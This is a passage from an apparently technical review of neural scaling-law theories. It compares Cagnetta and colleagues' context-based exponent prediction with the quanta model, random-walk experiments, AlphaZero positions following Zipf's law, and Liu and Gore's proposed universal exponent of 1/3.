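| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.116–0.166 | 0.132–0.155 |

This is the closest match between a predicted and a measured exponent for language so far, and nobody adjusted a constant to get it. The theory also predicts that dividing the amount of data by $n^{2\beta}$ and multiplying the loss by $n^{\gamma}$ turns the loss curves for different context lengths into a single curve. This held except for a LLaMA-style model trained on TinyStories, whose curves lined up best with a $\beta$ of about 0.65 instead of 0.88.

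The agreement depends somewhat on the range of data amounts used. With all 12 amounts of TinyStories data, the measured interval falls to 0.149–0.175, mostly below the prediction. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the formula to break down once the useful context approaches the longest text the model can read. The WikiText estimate of $\gamma$ uses only the first three context lengths, because the losses at longer contexts had not settled. Even with the most data, the useful context reached only a few tens of tokens, so the theory is untested for models that train on trillions of tokens and read whole books.

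Step 2 is the assumption most likely to fail. If a network were slow to learn from the context within reach, that slowness would set the exponent instead of the statistics of the text. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this of kernel methods and shallow networks, which struggle as the context gets longer. In their transformers, the loss at context lengths up to 12 tokens approached its minimum faster than the overall scaling law. So the statistics of the text predict the exponent only for networks that extract structure from context well enough, presumably by learning features.

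The mathematics resembles that of the quanta model if each distance $n$ is treated as an item to be learned. Reaching one token further back lowers the loss by an amount proportional to $n^{-(\gamma+1)}$ and takes an amount of data proportional to $n^{2\beta}$. For the $k$th item in the quanta model, the corresponding quantities are $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ and $k^{\alpha+1}$, so its formula is the special case in which $2\beta = 1+\gamma$. Real text doesn't satisfy that condition. For TinyStories, $2\beta$ is 1.76 and $1+\gamma$ is 1.325, so the data needed grows faster with distance than the benefit shrinks. The quanta formula would predict an exponent of 0.245, well above the measured one.

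### Does the data need a power law?

Most of these derivations get a power law in the loss by assuming one in the data, whether in frequencies of use, eigenvalues or correlations. The clearest counterexample is the random walks of Barkeshli and colleagues, where the loss followed a power law although nothing in the data did. Their parameter exponent was 1.03, from which the quanta relation predicts a data exponent of 0.51 and simple refinement theories predict 1.03. The measured data exponent was 0.75.

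The formula $\gamma/(2\beta)$ doesn't apply to random walks, because the next step depends only on the current position, so a longer context adds nothing. All the learning happens within a context of one token, in the part of the loss that Cagnetta and colleagues assume falls quickly. An exponent of 0.75 is large compared with those for language, so the two results fit together fairly well. Perhaps networks produce steep power laws on their own as they learn local statistics, and language has a much smaller exponent because its structure extends over long distances. This is a guess, since the random walks and the natural text came from separate experiments.

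*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) used board games to study a separate question: whether a network trained on data that follows a power law learns it in the order that the quanta model predicts. AlphaZero is a program that learns games by playing against itself. The positions in its games followed Zipf's law, for much the same reason as in a tree of branching skills: each extra move multiplies the number of possible positions and divides the games among them.

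The AlphaZero agents improved their predictions on common positions before rare ones, even though common positions tend to be harder to judge. These occur early in a game, when the outcome is furthest away. Frequency affected the order of learning more than difficulty did here, unlike in the artificial tasks where prerequisites determined the order.

In some games, late positions were unusually common, and larger agents could play worse in those games. They seemed to focus on frequent endgame positions at the expense of more important early ones. A position's frequency in the training data can therefore differ from its usefulness for winning, whereas in language modelling every token counts equally towards the loss. Board positions also differ from skills, since one skill may apply to thousands of positions. The study supports the idea that networks learn in order of frequency, but it doesn't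 show that they learn in discrete units.

### One exponent, several mechanisms

Liu and Gore reject the premise that exponents depend on the details of the data. Their theory gives an exponent of 1/3 for both data and parameters. They consider both Hoffmann's 0.28 and Besiroglu's 0.37 close to 1/3. But those two values are about as far apart as the quanta prediction for the refit (0.26) and the prediction of equal exponents (0.35), so agreement this loose doesn't show which theory is right.

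The theories also differ on how best to divide computing power, which is roughly proportional to parameters times training tokens, between model size and training text. If the exponents for parameters and data are equal, the best use of a hundredfold increase is a model ten times as large trained on ten times as much text. In the quanta model, data should grow as $N^{1+\alpha}$. For $\alpha = 0.35$, the same increase should go to a model only 7 times as large trained on 14 times as much text. Liu and Gore found that the best models in the Hoffmann and Farseer families agreed well with the equal split. But the two recommended model sizes differ by a factor of only 1.4, and the loss changes little near the best size, so the difference is hard to measure.

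Cagnetta and colleagues measured exponents of about 0.185 on one dataset and 0.141 on another. These results could still be consistent with a universal exponent, because the fits did not subtract a floor from the loss. If the loss were a floor plus a term falling as $D^{-1/3}$, the slope of the whole loss would be one third of the fraction that is reducible. The measured slopes would then imply that 56% of the loss was reducible on the first dataset and 42% on the second. The slope should also decline as the data increase and the reducible fraction shrinks, which happened on TinyStories but not on WikiText. The comparison is loose in any case, because Liu and Gore derive their data exponent for training that uses each piece of text once.

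A theory that predicts the correct exponent is most convincing when it does so from quantities measured separately. The formula $\gamma/(2\beta)$ has predicted exponents correctly this way, but only for small models and two datasets.

Predicting the exponent correctly doesn't reveal the mechanism inside the network. A model might use more distant tokens because it has formed new attention heads, or because existing heads pick out distant tokens more accurately. The exponent would be the same in both cases as long as the useful context grew at the same rate. The quanta formula doesn't identify the mechanism either, because theories without skills also produce it.

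Changing the data on purpose would separate the theories better than measuring more exponents on ordinary text. For example, researchers could shuffle the sentences within each document, measure $\gamma$ and $\beta$ again, and use the formula of Cagnetta and colleagues to predict the new exponent before training anything. If Liu and Gore are right, the exponents should stay the same and only the constants in front should change. To test the quanta model, researchers could make rare skills more common without altering the skills themselves, which should lower $\alpha$ and therefore both exponents. But doing this on real text requires a list of skills and their frequencies, which nobody has.
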